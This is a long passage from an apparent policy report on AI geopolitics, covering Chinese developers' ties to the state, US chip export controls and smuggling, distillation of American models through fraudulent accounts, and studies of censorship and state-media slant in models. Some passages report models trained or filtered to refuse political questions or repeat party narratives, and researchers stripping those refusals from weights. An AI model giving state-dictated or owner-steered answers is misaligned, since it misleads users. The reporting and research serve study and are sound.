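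In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to a list of companies subject to export restrictions, saying that Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that this had no factual basis. In the same month the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL to its list of "Chinese military companies", and both companies said that the Pentagon had made a mistake.

Being on the Pentagon's list is weak evidence that a company supplies the Chinese military. The law defines contributing to the Chinese defence industry so broadly that links to certain ministries or industrial zones can be enough to put a company on the list, even if it has never sold the army anything.

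The denials are also weak evidence. A Chinese company has strong commercial reasons to deny military work, since admitting it could mean losing access to American chips and foreign customers, and secrecy law might prevent it from confirming a contract anyway. The best-supported conclusion is that the military can get these models whenever it wants, through the published weights or through the duty to assist. An American developer can refuse to supply the Pentagon, though it faces consequences for doing so, whereas no leading Chinese developer has publicly refused the Chinese armed forces anything.

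### How much room do the companies have?

The export list is good evidence that Beijing consults its developers rather than managing them like departments of one ministry. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limits on sending technology abroad. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said that some of the limits on AI changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Their comments appeared on the state-linked account, which had an interest in making the process look reasonable, but the exemption for remote access is just what a developer with foreign customers would have asked for.

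Some of these companies depend heavily on foreign customers. When MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it reported that more than 70 percent of its revenue came from outside mainland China. If officials made Chinese models look unsafe to foreigners, they would damage companies they want to succeed.

Agencies also have different goals. The CAC alone issued the first draft of the 2023 measures, which required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, which it issued with six other agencies, requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and exempts research. Some of those agencies exist to promote industry or science, and they probably argued for the changes.

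A Chinese AI company may have one agency's support while another investigates it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in September 2026 the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. A month later, DeepSeek had reportedly obtained clearance under the commerce ministry's new export system.

Chinese AI developers have freedom to make their own decisions, but it depends on officials' goodwill. They choose their own products, prices and research, and they can influence a rule while officials are still drafting it. They have much less influence once a senior official decides that something is a matter of national security.

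### What can a company do about an order?

A Chinese company can sue a government agency under the Administrative Litigation Law, and companies win some ordinary cases. But that law bars courts from hearing disputes over national defence and foreign affairs, and the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Meta and Manus therefore could not challenge the April order in a Chinese court. The courts also answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders openly reject judicial independence.

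American law on foreign takeovers is closer to Chinese law than one might expect. A US court cannot overrule a president who blocks a purchase on national security grounds, but it can require a fair procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond.

Chinese companies have challenged the Pentagon in American courts. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge in Washington to suspend its designation as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then removed it from the list. That same year, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. When the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year later, Didi, by contrast, said that it sincerely accepted the decision.

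American developers also prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did over the June export order. But Anthropic could publicly dispute the government's evidence while negotiating, and one of its customers could sue.

Public criticism of the government is far riskier in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later officials halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Ant Group, the payments company that Ma controlled. Ant promised to "embrace regulation" and did not sue.

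## How do chip export controls shape who can build frontier models?

Chinese developers are subject to the Chinese government, but the best chips they can get are subject to American law. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it began to restrict foreign data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies. The controls have left Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals. Even so, Chinese developers have released models within several months of comparable American ones, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, smugglers brought others into China, and some developers apparently trained their models on American models' answers.

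### Who makes an AI chip

Very few companies can do any one step in making an AI chip. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips using software mainly from American suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

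China has companies at most of these steps, but they are behind. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC prints fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control chips that never enter the country. It extends American export law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover almost every advanced chip. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes with American design software for a Chinese customer. The sale needs a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's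 export control bureau, even though the buyer and seller are both foreign.

TSMC could in theory ignore the rule, but it would risk losing its American machines, software and customers. When the US government used the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

### One chip from design to data centre

If a Malaysian company wanted to put Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre in Johor and rent them to a developer in Beijing, the US government could intervene at nearly every step.

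1. **Design.** Nvidia designs the chip in California. BIS can restrict the design software itself, and for a few weeks in 2025 it required suppliers to get licences for sales to China.
2. **Manufacturing.** TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), TSMC must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. That is easy with a well-known American designer and harder with an unknown one.
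3. **Memory and packaging.** A packaging company joins the processor to its memory and must make similar checks. Since December 2024, selling the memory to China on its own has also required a licence.
4. **Shipment.** Since 19 November 2026 the seller has needed a licence to send the finished chips to Malaysia, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.
5. **Use.** The sale also needs a licence if the seller knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. If the data centre starts with a Japanese customer and switches to a Chinese one a year later, it needs a licence then.

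The presumption in the second step came after researchers found in 2024 that a Huawei AI chip contained a part made by TSMC, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. The November rule gives designers based in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

### From the first controls to the H20

BIS sets many of its limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

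The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as fast as its best chip but had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test. BIS also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries and extended its controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

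Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored below the new limit but had fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained models. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in exchange for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

### The diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to decide where frontier AI could be built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers and covered chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

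| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | Companies based there could hold them freely |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | Licences, with a cap on each country's total | Licence |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

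A customer in the middle tier could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is about 1,700 H200s, enough for a university but far too few to train a frontier model. Larger purchases counted towards the country's cap, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s through 2027. Cloud companies from the top tier could get a general authorisation to build elsewhere, but Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that BIS would have limited where they put their chips. A Polish company would therefore have needed the US government's approval to build a frontier model.

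The control on model weights exempted published weights. BIS could hardly require a license for a file that anyone can download, but the exemption let developers avoid the control by publishing their weights.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allies. According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS also warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, so the United States claims some authority over Chinese chips as well.

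The withdrawal seemed to leave Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries free to buy advanced chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A year later, in guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that these sales had required licences all along, because the requirement predated the diffusion rule. It is unclear how many chips exporters had shipped by then. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

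### Permission to sell, then limits on renting

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) followed in January with a rule that replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and keep barred organisations from using the chips, even remotely.

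Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to BIS's 2009 opinion that remote use is not an export. According to The New York Times, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre.

The November rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts such arrangements by regulating the chips. It requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, fewer than it took to train South Korea's A.X K1, a model below the frontier. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies too little computing power at any one site to train a leading model quickly. They could still rent small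 amounts from many unconnected sites, but training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

Data centres that already supply more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models. BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, and threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Gulf states face separate conditions on their purchases.

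The same rule formally removed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, so no standing American rule lists frontier model weights as a controlled item. This helps explain why officials used a private letter against Anthropic in June.

Congress may go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that on 9 December the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

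- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to match American controls.

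These bills would write into law restrictions that a president can now change by regulation. The MATCH Act could matter most in the long run because limiting chipmaking machines and their maintenance affects how many chips China can make, while a ban on Blackwell sales limits only what it can buy. But a negotiated change softened the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them.

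### Evidence that the controls work

Export controls have their clearest effect on compute. China has received only about a tenth of it since 2022, even counting chips made there. Domestic production has grown from a low base. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has expanded since. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

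Smuggling has offset part of the shortage. The chip research company SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the server use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Epoch AI's estimate also implies a very large smuggling trade.

US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which the company denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Nvidia now plans to require many foreign cloud companies to run software that can track its processors for American audits.

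Prices are harder to hide than shipments. In early November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. By then, Nvidia had told its foreign cloud partners that they must do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. Later that month, after the new rule, renting a B300 cost 7 percent less than at the end of October, and data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A high price inside China and a falling one outside it are what one would expect if the controls are keeping chips from Chinese buyers, although a few weeks of prices could also reflect other changes in demand.

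The newest evidence concerns release dates. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, and the new rule could delay the model until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's depends on a total cut-off, which the rule does not impose. But the reports are more credible because Chinese developers have little reason to tell customers and investors that they are about to slow down.

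Zhipu has also shown how a company can adapt. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

### Why the gap between models settles little

Some hacking tests show a larger gap than most general rankings do. In July UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and leading American models in a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, the best closed models gained full control on about twenty and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary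 customers would see a smaller difference.

Even a perfect measurement of how far behind Chinese models are would not show whether export controls work, because nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls. If they are seven months behind, for example, their benchmark scores would be the same whether the controls caused the whole delay or none of it.

A small gap can also reflect chips that the controls did not yet cover. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which surprised many Americans in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and BIS restricted it a year later. V3 therefore showed what a skilled team could do with chips that the 2022 rule allowed, but provided little evidence of what would happen once those chips were restricted.

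Benchmarks also test only finished models, while a shortage of compute may mainly affect a developer's other work. A developer with few chips can put most of them into one good model, but it will run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and take longer to produce the next model. If the US aims to limit how widely China can use AI, the controls would partly succeed if a Chinese developer had a high-scoring model but too few chips to run it for many people.

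A growing gap would also be ambiguous, because American companies increasingly use their own models for research, which could widen their lead even without export controls. A better test will be whether, after February 2027, developers that relied on foreign data centres slow down while those that trained on chips inside China do not. If so, the remote-access rule will be the likely cause.

### Distillation

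American developers have meanwhile restricted distillation, which Chinese companies also used. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the good ones. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a small one that behaves like a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

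OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and favours strict chip controls. Outsiders cannot check its account records, but the Chinese internet regulator's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that at least some of the traffic was real.

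Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error behind a good answer, but it does not replace ordinary training. If each of those 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of what A.X K1 was trained on. Answers from a stronger model are most useful in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. A developer that uses distillation still needs thousands of chips for the rest of training.

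OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding much of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. One person told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5. If so, Zhipu had been relying on answers from American models more than its public results suggested. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing pressure from the chip rule and these safeguards at the same time. This overlap will make it difficult to tell which one caused any slowdown in 2027.

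### China's counter-controls

China has similar power over minerals. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into chips, magnets and the machines that make chips. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, China banned sales of both to the United States the day after Washington announced new chip controls.

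In October 2025 China adopted its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for uses in advanced chips. Within weeks the Chinese and American governments agreed to a truce. China suspended its rule for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American control over chips is therefore strong, but using it risks Chinese retaliation against the supply chain on which American developers also depend.

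China has also restricted purchases of the chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. In 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia products. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been told not to let H200s into the country, although Beijing later approved purchases by a few large companies. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, while sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

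Some of the shortage that Chinese developers now face comes from their own government's decision to turn down chips they wanted to buy. Beijing wants to give Huawei customers, and says it fears that American chips could contain tracking devices or remote switches. The Chip Security Act would make that fear more reasonable. In July, when Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

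## Do political demands change what models say?

Chinese political demands have very probably changed what Chinese models say about Chinese politics. Those models refuse many questions that American models answer, and China's internet regulator has described how companies altered their products to block political content. Governments also influence models they do not regulate, because developers everywhere train on web text that includes state media. The US government has required "neutral" AI from its suppliers since 2025, but tests so far have not clearly shown that American models changed as a result.

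### Three routes to a slanted answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and it replies with an apology or an official slogan. A government could have caused this in three ways.

1. The developer trained the model to follow a rule. A Chinese company can comply with the "core socialist values" requirement by training its model to refuse certain questions. The refusal is then in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.
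2. The developer added a filter to its service. Separate software checks questions and answers and blocks some of them, while the weights stay the same.
3. The model learned from state-influenced text. If most Chinese web pages on a subject repeat the official account, a model trained on them may repeat it too, even if its developer is in California and has never heard from a Chinese official.

Researchers can partly separate these by changing one thing at a time.

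| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights and the developer's own service | The service has a filter or extra instructions | The service runs a different version of the model |
| The same question in two languages | The training text differs between the languages | The developer trained the model to be more careful in one of them |
| Sensitive and harmless questions about one country | The developer restricts the sensitive topics | The model saw less text about those topics |
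| Models from before and after a new rule | Developers changed their models to comply | Anything else they changed in the meantime |

DeepSeek's R1 has both a filter and trained refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. *R1dacted* (2025) studies the refusals that remain when R1 is downloaded and run locally, without those filters. Other researchers have removed many of these refusals by retraining the model or editing its weights.

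*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put questions about Taiwan to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through a commercial gateway. Some of the sensitive questions produced a server error instead of an answer, probably because a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Alibaba has not published the model's weights, so outsiders cannot check how it would have answered.

### Which questions Chinese models refuse

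The most careful comparison of refusals is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and posts that Chinese censors had deleted.

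When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. CEIAS, a research institute, gives the range for Chinese models as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Some answers were also completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals are, because models also give false answers about subjects they had little training data on. DeepSeek's error rate was about 22 percent, while BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8 percent, within the range of the American models.

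Pan and Xu tested two explanations for the refusals other than political demands. Refusals fell when questions were asked in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of that gap. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics. They should have refused harmless questions too if they were simply weaker or built for customers with other interests.

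The study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which may have made its developers more permissive. In the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. Regulators like to advertise success, but this account is some evidence of causation because it directly links an official demand to changes in both data and filters.

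### The American government's tests

CAISI has also measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

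That December, CAISI found a larger difference between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with the September ones. The cause could be Chinese training text, or a decision by Moonshot to be careful mainly in the language of the users Chinese regulators care about most.

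*Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The tests that found a difference between languages covered other products and questions, and consumer chatbots may have filters that work in every language.

CAISI works for a rival government, and its political superiors use its results and affect when they are released. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then went unreleased for months while the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

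None of this makes the numbers wrong, and Pan and Xu found a difference in the same direction with their own questions. The bigger limitation is that CAISI tested only for Chinese party narratives, so its results cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's narratives.

CAISI has also published little on censorship in newer models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, which would have let it test the weights without DeepSeek's filters, but its report covers only ability and cost. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was about hacking.

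### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without its developer's cooperation. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched the Chinese text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of this text in the data.

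Next they tested whether such text changes a model. They took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it further on different sets of Chinese documents. A copy trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles answered questions about the Chinese government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less, so only part of the effect is specific to the official scripts. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the copy with the most scripted training called China a democratic country.

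The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. Nine assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, their choices split almost evenly.

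Waight and colleagues then compared several models' answers in English with their answers in the main languages of 37 other countries. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated the work with 2026 models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone would not show that state media causes the favourable answers, but together with the training experiment it makes that explanation likely.

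Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both Chinese and English. Its developer's choices probably matter as well as the training text in each language, because the text alone should have made DeepSeek much more like its American rivals in English.

Censorship also removes text from training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated.

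Languages with little independent writing online are the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

The language of a question can matter more than the developer's nationality. In a Policy Genome audit described by CEPA, DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine largely accurately in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Russian web text is a better explanation for this than Chinese regulation, although the audit had only seven questions. In an Estonian study, by contrast, DeepSeek added to its answer about atrocities in Bucha that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

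Fortune (2026) points out that nobody has shown that Beijing planted text to change American models. The state wrote most of this text to persuade human readers. But governments now have a reason to write for models too, and other governments have a reason to keep that text out. The developers of TildeOpen, a European model, filter Russian state propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) justifies this partly by citing the Latvian media regulator's restrictions on Russian state-controlled sites. The developers chose to filter the data themselves, but they relied on a government's judgment about which sources were propaganda.

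### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It is therefore much narrower than China's rules, which apply to every chatbot offered to the public. An American developer could sell agencies a different version and leave its public model unchanged.

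The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. Its only example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. The White House budget office (OMB) left out the example when it restated the principle that December.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about any changes made to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government, which would include China, the European Union and probably California. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under Trump's order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The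 guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged developers to fight the order. His office argued in a letter that using federal purchasing to push companies towards certain political views is unconstitutional. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) makes the more practical criticism that vendors evaluate their own models and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also points out that agencies kept using xAI's Grok after it promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. A neutrality rule that officials enforce only against models they dislike would itself be a political demand.

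### Have American models changed?

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested six models on more than two dozen political questions (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent, according to The Decoder. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which probably led some models to present only one side. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

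The test suggests that the order has not made American models conservative. It cannot show whether they have shifted politically, because that requires asking the same questions before and after the order. Brookings tested seven chatbots and concluded that, apart from Grok, they "have not evolved significantly" in response to Washington politics.

Two changes do fit the order. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less political bias than earlier ones on roughly 500 of its own questions, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) found that a newer Claude model refused to take two political quizzes that its predecessor had answered readily. But both companies also had commercial reasons for these changes. Schaul cites a survey of 10,000 Americans in which people preferred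 neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position.

A left-leaning answer also doesn't show that a left-leaning government wanted it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok leaned right by too little to distinguish from chance. The text that models are trained on is a likely cause. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, and found that it leaned left before the later training that shapes a model's answers.

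A model's answers don't always reflect its government's wishes, and DeepSeek is the clearest example. In the Post's test, it leaned left almost as much as GPT-5.5 and argued against the death penalty, which China still uses. Beijing's rules restrict what DeepSeek says about the Communist Party, but its opinions on many other subjects probably come from the same English-language text that American models learn from, or from those models' answers.

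### When the owner changes the answers

A company's owner can change a model faster than a government can. In 2025 xAI admitted that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic, as Waight and colleagues note. Nextgov reports that Grok's answers also moved towards Elon Musk's views after he publicly promised to fix the model. Google had a similar problem from the other political direction in 2024, when it suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after the model produced historically inaccurate ones, apparently because the company had overcorrected for racial bias.

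Musk worked in the Trump administration for part of 2025, and xAI sells Grok to the government. If Grok moves to the right, it may be because Musk wants it to, because xAI hopes to please officials, or both. Grok's answers would look the same in each case, so only internal documents or testimony could show which explanation is right.

To measure the effect of the next government rule on a closed model, researchers will need to question the model repeatedly before the rule takes effect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, but could not tell whether xAI had intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved the February conversations. One saved set may not be enough, because *Robustness of Chatbot LLM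 Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' political judgments can also change from day to day.

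## Are developers outside the United States and China independent?

No leading developer outside the United States and China is independent of governments. Mistral, the strongest of them, is a private French company, but it trains on Nvidia chips, supplies the French armed forces and has several public investors. In the Gulf, state funds and ruling families control the main developers, which also need American permission to buy chips. Developers outside the two countries can protect customers from a sudden American cut-off like the one in June 2026, but the customer gets a weaker model, and the customer's own government usually gains influence over it.

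### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its best model, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion weights. The company released a preview of the model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training.

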